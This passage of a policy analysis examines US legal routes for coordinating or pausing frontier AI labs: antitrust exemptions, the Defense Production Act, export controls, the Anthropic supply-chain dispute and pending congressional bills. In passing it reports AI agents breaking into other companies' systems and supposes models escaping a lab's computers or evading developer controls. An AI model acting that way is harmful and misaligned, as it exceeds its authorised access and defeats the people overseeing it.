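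Whether a slowdown would protect A's lead depends on its terms. A common ceiling of 10 units would not obviously do so, because a smaller lab whose largest run had used 4 units could more than double that size during the six months while A stood still. A rule that halved every lab's rate of growth would protect A much better, because the smaller lab would need longer to catch up. Officials who worry about shielding leading labs from competition should therefore examine the formula before rejecting slowdowns altogether.

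Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions so that they can agree on limits themselves. The two requests are compatible, because Congress may take years to write rules and the labs want to talk in the meantime. But Ferguson's doubt is reasonable, since companies that can set their own limits have less reason to help Congress set stricter ones. An exemption that expired after a year or two would reduce this problem.

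Congress looks no easier to persuade. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate under an exemption, because they could collude and stifle competition.

Hanley and Rao, who want structured safety talks instead of an exemption, work at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against corporate monopolies. Some lawyers who advise companies also think current law leaves room for joint safety work. Miller, of Vinson & Elkins, wrote in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the labs could do more of it than the debate over a waiver suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors in November whether an exemption is needed, and one of the positions it offered them was that it is not.

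These critics are right about most of what labs need to do together. Trade associations already manage the legal risk. Their lawyers approve meeting agendas and stop any discussion of prices, and an outside body collects sensitive data and gives members only the totals. With rules like these, the labs could compare tests, report incidents and write standards. The same rules would not make the compute cap legal, because the cap's purpose is to stop companies from competing in a way they otherwise would.

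Felstead also opposes a general exemption and wants a narrow one with conditions that prevent ordinary collusion. The argument for a narrow exemption is that company lawyers may advise against even lawful cooperation if it could lead to years in court. *Buist* is a real example of that risk, although a quick dismissal would ease the lawyers' concerns.

### Section 708 of the Defense Production Act

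One law already allows a supervised exemption. The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, is better known for letting the president direct industry in an emergency. Section 708 instead lets companies make a voluntary agreement that the government sponsors, and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. The procedure has five main steps:

1. **A finding of danger.** The president, or a Senate-confirmed official acting for the president, finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defence or to preparations for it. The Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure and preparing for emergencies.
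2. **Permission to talk.** An official acting for the president consults the attorney general and the FTC's chairman, then gets the attorney general's approval before bringing in companies.
3. **Supervised meetings.** The official gives public notice and chairs the meetings where companies develop the agreement. The government keeps a full transcript. Meetings are open unless there is a legal reason to close them, such as classified information.
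4. **Two written approvals.** The official certifies that the agreement is necessary. The attorney general, after consulting the FTC's chairman, must find that no less anticompetitive agreement could reasonably achieve the purpose, and that it could not be achieved without an agreement.
5. **A time limit.** The agreement lasts up to five years, and the government can renew it by repeating the approvals. The official or the attorney general can also change it or end it early.

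A company that follows the agreement then has a defence against civil and criminal cases under federal antitrust law and similar state laws. The defence also covers the meetings that produced the agreement. Subscribers could still sue, and the company would have to prove that it complied with the agreement and the statute. It would lose the defence if the plaintiffs showed that it acted in order to violate antitrust law. The defence would not help in Europe, where companies cannot get an individual waiver and must judge for themselves whether an agreement qualifies for the general exception in EU law.

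The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used section 708 in 2020, when hospitals were short of masks, gloves and other supplies. Manufacturers and distributors could deliver supplies where they were needed faster if they shared information about stocks and orders, but the same information would also help them divide the market among themselves. FEMA held a public meeting on 21 May to develop an agreement, which took effect on 17 August, 88 days later. Companies then needed a more detailed plan of action for each type of product. The first, for protective equipment, came in December, about nine months after the national emergency began. FEMA supervised the work and restricted who could see commercially sensitive data.

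Eighty-eight days is much longer than the 27 that OpenAI took to prepare Astra for release after its first warning, so the labs would have to make their agreement before they needed it. They could sign a general agreement now and attach plans for particular dangers, such as a model that helps novices make a pathogen. If CAISI's testers then found such a model at lab A, both labs could limit the use of that model or similar ones on terms the attorney general had already approved. Rosen and Covino's warning system lacks an agreed response from the labs, and this arrangement would provide one.

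A legal agreement could also include penalties. In the game between A and B, each lab could deposit money that it would lose if inspectors caught it breaking the agreement. But Section 708 does not force any lab to sign, so a lab that stayed out could still release its model and collect the reward.

The compute cap would be the hardest proposal to justify under section 708. The pandemic agreement was meant to get more supplies to hospitals, and an older agreement with shipping companies gives the Pentagon more cargo space in a war. The cap would instead restrict supply, at least for six months. The Act does not clearly rule that out, and an official could argue that slowing the development of models capable of hacking protects critical infrastructure. But the attorney general would have to explain why holding back only the dangerous models would not be enough. A pause that begins when a model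 fails a test would therefore be much easier to approve than a general cap.

| | Business review letter | Joint research under the 1984 Act | Section 708 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who convenes** | The labs | The labs | An official acting for the president |
| **What triggers action** | The labs' request | The labs' own plan | A finding of a threat to national defence |
| **Which measures follow** | Those the labs describe | Joint research, testing or standards | Those the attorney general approves |
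| **Which labs** | Those that apply | Those that join | Those that sign |
| **Legal authority** | Justice Department rules | An act of Congress | An act of Congress |
| **How anyone checks** | Mostly the labs' own account | A notice to the two agencies | Officials at meetings; records open to them |
| **How it ends** | The department changes its mind | The labs end the project | After five years, unless ended or renewed |
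| **Protection from private lawsuits** | None | Single damages instead of triple | A defence the lab must prove |

Section 708 meets several of the critics' objections to an exemption. Officials would attend the meetings, the FTC's chairman would have a say, and the agreement would expire. The section's weakness is that the labs cannot start the process without the White House. President Trump or an official acting for him would have to find a threat serious enough to justify it, and the attorney general would have to agree that rivals should cooperate to meet that threat. The administration has already dismissed a similar request as an attempt to keep out competitors. A president willing to make that finding about the threat might not need the labs' consent, because other parts of the same Act give the president compulsory powers over industry.

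## What a president could order without a new law

A willing president could quickly make the finding that section 708 requires. In June 2026 President Trump used the required wording in a finding about munitions and supply chains, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. But section 708 binds only the labs that sign, so the president would need to compel any lab that refused to join.

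Suppose the president ordered labs not to deploy or further train any model above a set threshold for 90 days. The threshold could be a score on the NSA's hacking test or an amount of computing power. The order would bind A and B equally, so neither would lose customers to the other by obeying. But it would need a legal basis. Several laws let the government collect information from companies or restrict what they send abroad, but very few let it stop work inside an American company.

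### Reports on AI training under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act is broad. The law professor Dan Farber (2026), in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*, suggested that a truly socialist president should read it carefully. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complained for the libertarian Cato Institute that presidents of both parties use it for general economic intervention. A court would probably accept that dangerous AI models concern the national defence, but it is harder to say what the Act allows a president to do about them.

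Section 705 allows the president to demand reports, inspect records and issue subpoenas, either to administer the Act or to study whether American industry can meet defence needs. Joe Biden used it in his 2023 executive order on AI. Companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, the security of the weights and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and power.

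In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. It had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Critics had argued that Congress meant section 705 for surveys of factories and supplies, not for safety regulation, but no court ruled on the question.

Trump's revocation left section 705 unchanged, so a president could require the reports again with a new order. Lab B would then have to disclose its biological test results even without an agreement with CAISI. That would help the government find out which models are above the threshold, but section 705 doesn't let it stop labs from training them. The maximum penalty for wilfully refusing to answer is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The fine is too small to deter a lab, though the risk of prison might deter its executives.

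### Telling a lab how to use its computers

Section 101 of the Act lets the government direct production by requiring a company to accept government orders and fill them before other customers' orders. These priority orders make a company do more work, so they would not help the government impose a pause.

Section 101 also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities to promote the national defence. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, an allocation order called a directive can require a company to stop or reduce production, or not to use certain facilities. This is the closest any existing law comes to the 90-day order. In April 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the allocation power to stop exporters from shipping masks and gloves abroad without its approval.

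However, the regulations reserve allocation for shortages that priority orders cannot fix. The government held back masks because American hospitals needed them. If it stopped A and B from training dangerous models, it would be trying to reduce the supply rather than relieve a shortage at the Pentagon.

A president's lawyers might therefore change the reason for the order. They could argue that defenders urgently need the labs' computers to find and repair software flaws, and the order could allocate the largest clusters to that work for 90 days. Training would stop because the machines were busy. This would fit the Act much better, but only if the need was real and the government used the machines. If officials had already announced that they wanted a pause, a judge might well treat that need as a pretext. The order would also leave A and B free to sell models they had already trained.

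Section 707 would protect a lab from damages if it broke a contract to comply with the Act. If a lab refused, a court could order it to comply, which would matter more than the $10,000 fine.

Sections 101 and 705 are temporary, unlike sections 707 and 708. Their last long renewal ran to 30 September 2025, so any use since then depends on later extensions. The government was still using the Act in autumn 2026. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million for refineries on 8 October. In November the Pentagon and the Commerce Department launched a survey of about 500 manufacturers, which Newsroom America filed under the Act. These actions suggest that the temporary powers are in force but do not prove it for section 101, so a lab's lawyers would check the expiry date first.

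### Emergency economic powers need a foreign threat

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 has much heavier penalties, including up to 20 years in prison. The president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. The government can then investigate, block or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Presidents mostly use the Act for sanctions.

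If Chinese intelligence were stealing model weights, the threat would clearly be foreign, and the president could prohibit dealings with the companies involved. Biden's 2023 order also used the Act to seek reports from cloud companies about foreign customers who rent computers to train large models. The 90-day order, however, is aimed at dangers such as lab A's model escaping from the lab's own computers in Oregon, where both the danger and the property would be American.

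A lawyer could argue that the Act reaches A through its foreign shareholders, since it covers "any interest" that a foreigner has in property. That reading would put almost every large American company under the president's control during an emergency. The Supreme Court has recently been unwilling to read the Act so broadly. In February 2026 it held that the power to "regulate" imports did not include the power to impose tariffs.

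The Act also excludes most trade in information and informational materials. In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on that exception to block Trump's restrictions on TikTok. A lab could argue that its chatbot's answers are informational materials too. That argument would be weaker if export controls already covered the model, because the exception does not protect controlled items.

### Export controls and secrecy orders

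Export controls have already stopped the deployment of frontier models. A June ban on foreign users led Anthropic to take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline for everyone. A lab that cannot reliably tell which customers are American may have no other way to comply.

The Commerce Department's export controls rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which is permanent. The department can require a licence to send technology abroad. It can also require one to show technology to a foreign national inside the United States, which officials call a "deemed export". In January 2025 the department issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but it abandoned the rule that May.

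Controls on deemed exports could slow training as well as deployment. If a lab had to keep foreign nationals away from a model's weights, some of its researchers would have to stop working on that model. American staff could continue, as could permanent residents, who do not count as foreign for this purpose. One lab might lose a tenth of its team and a rival a third, so the controls would slow them by arbitrary amounts. A lab that could check its customers' nationality could also keep selling to Americans throughout the 90 days.

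Courts have little room to review export control decisions, because Congress exempted them from the law normally used to challenge agencies, though a lab could still bring a constitutional claim. This makes export controls attractive to an administration that wants to act quickly. But the controls are meant to govern transfers to foreigners, and the government's legal position would weaken if officials more obviously used them to stop Americans from using an American product.

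The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid a patent applicant to disclose an invention if publication would harm national security. More than 6,000 such orders have been in force in recent years. Each lasts up to a year and can be renewed, and the inventor can claim compensation. A lab that keeps its training methods as trade secrets files no patent application, so the government cannot issue an order. Most academic cryptographers did not file applications in 1978 either. Even if a lab did receive an order, it could go on training in private, because the order would prevent only disclosure.

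### The government as a customer

The government can also use its contracts. A standard clause lets an official order a contractor to stop work for 90 days, the same period as in the president's order, but it covers only work under that contract. The clause does not apply if A trains its next model with investors' money.

The president could instead tell agencies to buy only from labs that pause. In 2021, Biden similarly required federal contractors to have their employees vaccinated against Covid-19, but several courts blocked the requirement. Federal law gives the president power to make government purchasing economical and efficient. A court might accept a rule about the models that agencies buy, but a rule about every model a contractor trains would be much harder to connect to purchasing.

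The strength of this pressure also depends on the size of a lab's defence sales, so a lab that sells only to consumers could ignore it.

| Power | Collect facts | Restrict transfer | Stop work | In force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Defense Production Act, section 705** | Yes | No | No | Apparently; temporary |
| **Defense Production Act, section 101** | No | Yes, in a shortage | Possibly, in a shortage | Apparently; temporary |
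| **Emergency economic powers** | On foreign dealings | Yes, with foreigners | Only with a foreign threat and interest | Yes, after declaring an emergency |
| **Export controls** | From licence applicants | Yes, to foreigners | Indirectly, through foreign staff | Yes |
| **Invention Secrecy Act** | From patent applications | Yes, for those inventions | No | Yes |
| **Federal contracts** | If the contract requires it | If the contract requires it | Only under the contract | Yes |

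### The steel mills and the limits of presidential power

If no statute authorizes an order, the president might claim that the Constitution does. Harry Truman tried this during the Korean War. On 8 April 1952, with steelworkers about to strike, he ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to keep them running. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

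Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that a president's order must rest on an act of Congress or on the Constitution, and that Truman's rested on neither. Later courts have more closely followed a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who wrote that a president's power is strongest when he acts with Congress's permission and weakest when he acts against its wishes. If Congress has said nothing, whether the president may act depends more on the circumstances. Truman was in the weakest position because in 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize businesses in labour disputes and had decided against it.

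A 90-day pause would be milder than a seizure because the labs would stay in their owners' hands, but the president would still be commanding private companies without a statute. Congress has not clearly forbidden such a pause, so the president would be in a better position than Truman was. That could change if Congress debated giving the president power to halt training and voted it down. The case for acting without Congress would be strongest in the first hours of an attack, for example if a lab's AI agents were hacking into power stations. It would be weaker if a model had only failed a test, because there might be time to ask Congress.

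The labs might also demand compensation, since the Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes. They might not win, because the Supreme Court held in 2002 that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe was not necessarily a taking, and 90 days is much shorter.

### Is a model a form of speech?

A lab could also invoke the First Amendment. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program and wanted to publish it. The State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence. He sued, and in 1999 a federal appeals court ruled two to one that the licensing rules were an unlawful restraint on speech. The judges reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the version of a program that people write and read, to express scientific ideas. They also objected that the rules set no firm deadlines for officials and did not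 provide for proper court review when a licence was refused.

*Bernstein* is a weaker precedent than people often assume. The court withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before any rehearing. Other appeals courts have since agreed that source code is speech, but in 2001 one of them upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs. It reasoned that the government was regulating what the program did, not the ideas in it.

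A lab's First Amendment argument against the 90-day order would be strongest against the part that stops it from publishing and weakest against the part that stops training. A ban on publishing a paper about a training method would be very hard to defend. A ban on publishing model weights is closer to *Bernstein*, but nobody can read ideas in the weights as a cryptographer reads source code, and a court could regard them as a machine. Training a model in a data centre communicates nothing until the lab releases the model.

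### How Anthropic became a supply-chain risk

The administration has already tried to force a lab to change its conduct. It wanted Anthropic to remove restrictions on how the military used its model, Claude, a change in the opposite direction from a pause. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the dispute in detail in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

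Intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do.

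On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since the first treats the company as a danger and the second as essential. Hegseth would also have had trouble with the Act's regulations, which let a company refuse a priority order if the buyer rejects its regular terms of sale. Anthropic's restrictions were arguably such terms.

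Dario Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The department issued the formal designation on 3 March, under two laws. It relied on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the undersecretary who had negotiated with Amodei. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" to a deal.

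OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In terms of the game between A and B, the government had punished the lab that kept a safeguard and left its rival free to take the business. But employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to Clearinghouse's case record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### Two courts and two definitions of risk

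The two laws required Anthropic to sue in two courts. In California it challenged the designation under section 3252 of title 10, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August.

She found that officials had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. Michael had warned in a memo that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but undisputed evidence showed that the company could not access or alter a model once the department had installed it. Section 3252 also did not let Hegseth forbid contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work. The Justice Department had conceded much of this when it told the court that contractors could still use Claude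 for other customers, as the law firm Wiley noted in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

Anthropic lost one claim in California, which was based on *Youngstown*. The company had argued that Trump had no power to tell every agency to stop using its products, and Lin held that it had not shown this. Presidents have far more freedom to decide what the government buys than to command a private company, but they may not use purchasing to punish speech.

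The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, refers to the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Challenges under it go to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, which ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted Hegseth's concern that an overly constrained model might shut down and make a military operation fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation.

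The two judges in the majority held that a company can be a supply-chain risk without any bad intent, so they considered Anthropic's actions rather than its motives. They reasoned that to "manipulate" a product could mean to control it skilfully, and to "deny" could mean to decline to allow a use. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had been concerned with deceptive and deliberate subversion. She wrote that, on the majority's reading, any contractor willing to enforce restrictions the department finds unreasonable becomes a certain risk.

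CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that ordinary licence terms could now get a supplier excluded. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticised the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described different threats. These are good objections, because a company that openly states its terms, unlike a saboteur, gives the Pentagon a chance to buy elsewhere. The Pentagon can reasonably want to avoid depending on a tool whose supplier may object to its use in a war, but it could have done so by ending the contract, which Anthropic had offered to help with.

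On 13 October Anthropic asked all active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought they probably would, because the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request appears to have still been pending in early December. Until the court acts, the Pentagon may exclude Claude under the 2018 law, but Lin's ruling prevents the wider boycott and the government-wide ban.

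### Whether a 90-day order would outlast a lawsuit

If courts moved as quickly as they did in the Anthropic dispute and the 1952 steel seizure, a pause without a statute behind it might last only a few weeks. Lin blocked the measures against Anthropic 27 days after Trump announced them. A judge stopped the steel seizure after 21 days, but the Supreme Court let the government keep the mills until it decided the case on day 55.

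But in its *Order* (2026) of 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Pentagon's other designation while the case continued. The judges did not want to manage how the military obtained AI during an active conflict, and they considered the financial harm to one company relatively contained. The designation had been in force for 206 days when they ruled on it in September. If judges treated a 90-day order with the same deference, the order would expire before they ruled on its legality.

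A president could therefore sometimes impose a short pause even on a doubtful legal basis. Labs might also obey without suing, as Anthropic did in June. But this would be an unreliable way to coordinate labs, because Lab B could sue and win an early injunction while Lab A was still observing the pause.

### What the labs have learned about sharing

The dispute did not end Anthropic's cooperation with the security agencies. The company briefed senior officials on Mythos while its lawsuits were under way, and later took its cryptographic findings to the government first. Labs have good reasons to keep talking to the government if they want it to take a danger seriously.

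The harm is clearer in commercial relationships. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with fears and doubts about working with it. The company estimated that the full measures would cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100 per cent and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, far more than its $200 million agreement was worth. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company argues that the September ruling leaves American firms open to punishment whenever they refuse a Pentagon demand. Another lab might decide it is safer not to sell to the Pentagon at all, or to sell without restrictions.

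Labs may also become more careful about what they say in public. According to Lin, Anthropic's private negotiations stayed respectful for months, and the government punished the company the day after Amodei's public refusal. A group of 38 people who work on AI told her court that such measures discourage open debate about the risks. The safest course for the next lab is to report a problem to an agency and say nothing publicly. Other labs would then depend on that agency for a warning.

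Even private reports carry a risk under the D.C. Circuit's reading. If a lab tells the Pentagon that its model is unreliable for some military task and limits that use, the limit can become the reason to exclude the lab. The official building the labs' incident-reporting system, Michael, also wrote the memo against Anthropic.

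## Bills and blueprints for a civilian regulator that could block or slow models

Congress could give an agency explicit power to stop a model, which would remove most of the doubt about a presidential order and bind every lab at once. By the first week of December 2026, members had put forward three serious proposals. Representative Lori Trahan had revised her FRONTIER Act. Three House members released a draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, and Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act the next day, according to announcements that Targeted News Service carried.

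All three proposals would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None would give the lead role to the NSA or the Director of National Intelligence.

| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Regulator** | A new Commerce office; in July's version, an under secretary for AI security | A new Commerce office | CAISI, with the commerce secretary deciding on blocks |
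| **Trigger** | In July's version, the size of the training run and the developer's spending | A planned release | Planned use inside the company or outside it |
| **Power to block** | Dangerous models | Any model without approval | Models that seem unacceptably dangerous |
| **Duties inside companies** | Independent verification | Independent verification | Government evaluators, binding standards, possible limits on pace |
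| **State laws** | Stronger ones survive | Stronger ones survive | Stronger ones survive |
| **Timetable** | Revised text published | Introduced 3 December | Emergency orders almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |
| **Support** | A Democrat, in talks with a Republican | A Democrat | Two Democrats and a Republican |

### Three ways to decide which models to stop

Trahan first introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. It would have required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, submit to independent audits and report critical safety incidents to the new under secretary, according to the sponsors' announcement on Capitol Releases.

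The July version defined a frontier model by the computing power used to develop it. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, the number in Biden's 2023 order, and counts both the original training and later modifications. If a lab used 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations to train a base model and another 0.2 × 10²⁶ to teach it to write software, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ would exceed the threshold. Heavier duties depended on how much a developer and its affiliates had spent on AI in the previous 36 months, so a company could not avoid them by moving its research into a subsidiary.

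Neither threshold measures what a model can do. A small company could stay below both and still give a small model a dangerous skill by training it on a much larger model's answers.

The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three proposals and sets no binding federal safety standards. Auditors would therefore mostly check whether a lab keeps commitments it wrote itself, and a lab that committed to little would pass easily.

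The MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. In June, officials decided which 20 or so customers could use GPT-5.6, but published no criteria. A licensing statute could set criteria, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal. If it restricted publication, it would need both the deadline and the right of appeal, because the judges in *Bernstein* objected to the encryption rules partly for lacking them.

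The SAFE AI draft goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test each model before staff or customers use it. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) adds mandatory incident reporting and civil penalties.

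The proposals would treat labs A and B differently, whose staff already use models that can help a novice produce a pathogen. Under FRONTIER, each lab would follow its own framework, so A might restrict its model while B did nothing, and an auditor could find both in compliance. The government would then have to decide that B's model was dangerous enough to block. Under MONITOR, neither lab would need a licence until it wanted to release its model. Under SAFE, evaluators would test both models against one standard before staff could use them. This comes closest to the shared auditor that Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023, and improves on their design because a lab could not refuse to sign.

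SAFE's liability rule adds a penalty that does not require an official to act. If courts read the rule as strict liability, Hugging Face could have sued OpenAI over the July break-in without proving that the company had been careless. Liability is a weaker deterrent for the worst cases, because a lab that caused a pandemic could not pay for all the harm and could lose no more than it owns.

The evaluators are the main expense. Putting ten at each of five frontier labs would take 50 people, while CAISI's entire staff in August was about 30. Someone would also have to define internal use. A lab produces many intermediate versions of a model during training, and requiring a government test before researchers could try each one would slow ordinary safety research too. A sensible rule would let a small, named team study an untested model in isolation and require the test before wider use.

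### How the bills stopped overriding the states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Companies dislike following a different law in each state, and federal law can override, or preempt, state rules.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called that draft the best federal framework yet for frontier safety, but thought its sweeping preemption of state law would do more harm than the rest would do good. The July bill's preemption was narrower. According to the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), it would override new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models but mostly leave states free to regulate how people use AI.

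In a September letter to Senate leaders (ARI 2026), a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute demanded still more: government-set standards, mandatory independent audits and a federal floor that states could build on. By December, all three proposals let stronger state laws stand. Jacobs calls SAFE "a floor – not a ceiling", and her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy, wants Utah to be able to set its own safeguards.

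This is useful insurance if the federal rules turn out weak, but it has a political drawback. Obernolte had presented the July bill as a national framework in his office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), and he is not formally a sponsor of the revised bill. Many Republicans and companies were willing to accept regulation only because it would set a single national rule.

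### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked for

OpenAI published a blueprint in June that would make CAISI the main institution. Frontier models would need assessments, and OpenAI expected a new industry of private assessors to carry them out. The Institute for Security and Technology pointed out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of the blueprint, that this requirement would be effective only if CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The institute added that with roughly five frontier labs, a government-run assessment might be faster and more independent.

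The blueprint also accepts liability for severe harms, with no blanket exemption for companies that follow the rules. But it states this only as a single principle, and the institute thought that whether the other duties had consequences would depend on turning that principle into a workable standard. OpenAI has an obvious interest in leaving that part vague, since its agents broke into other companies' systems a month later. It also has an interest in CAISI, a small civilian centre that already works with OpenAI and currently has no power to refuse it anything.

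Anthropic's framework, also from June, is modeled on aviation regulation. An airliner cannot carry passengers until the Federal Aviation Administration has certified its design, and the agency can later ground a whole fleet. In October Politico obtained a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress, and a company spokesperson said the bill represented the framework's proposals.

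The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine labs periodically. A lab could pay its own evaluators if the fee did not depend on the result. Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

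California's SB 53 uses nearly the same numbers to define the catastrophes that a company must plan for. Anthropic's draft turned them into a condition that the government would have to meet before it could act. Even if Lab A's model failed the biological trial badly, the company's lawyers could argue that the risk was not imminent because nobody was known to be planning an attack.

The case of Boeing's 737 MAX suggests how much the word "imminent" matters. Two of the planes crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. After the first crash, analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but the agency let the planes keep flying until after the second. A danger spread over decades is hard to call imminent, so an official with only the power in Anthropic's draft would have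 struggled to ground the fleet. Boeing's own employees had also done much of the certification work, which is a reason to worry about evaluators whom the labs choose and pay.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and wrote that it arguably made a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it already was. That comparison with existing law is plausible, because the Commerce Department used export controls to take Mythos 5 offline in June without having to show imminent harm, and a company could argue that a newer, narrower statute now set the limits. Anthropic had lost two models that way and had a strong commercial reason to want such limits. Some protection against arbitrary orders is reasonable, but a deadline and a quick appeal would provide it without requiring officials to wait for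 an emergency. Anthropic said after the criticism that it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

The following month, Dario Amodei went further in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing legislation that would require labs to assess risks, undergo tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. He also wanted the law to pace frontier development and set speed limits to stop AI from improving itself entirely without people. He still considered a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He said Anthropic had begun taking steps towards following the principles voluntarily and hoped to formalise them.

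Amodei argues in the essay that a responsible lab pushes its rivals to act more responsibly by attracting staff and customers, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He concedes that this works better when the lab is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. His company, Anthropic, therefore has a reason besides profit to prefer a slowdown that leaves it ahead.

### How a legal limit on pace would work

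SAFE is the first of these bills to directly address the pace of AI development. It would let CAISI require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs to developing them. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

Computing power is the easiest input to limit because inspectors can count chips. But better methods make each chip more productive. Suppose a lab's largest training run grows fourfold a year and better methods triple what each operation achieves. Effective computing power then grows 12-fold a year, or 144-fold in two years. If the law lets training runs only double each year, effective computing power grows sixfold a year, and the lab needs almost 2.8 years to reach the same 144-fold increase, a delay of about nine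 months. If AI researchers then speed up the work on methods, so that the yearly improvement is sixfold instead of threefold, growth returns to 12-fold a year and the delay disappears.

An input limit therefore works least well against the danger that worries Amodei most, AI accelerating its own development. CAISI would have to keep tightening the limit as methods improved, or also restrict the computing power that labs use for automated research.

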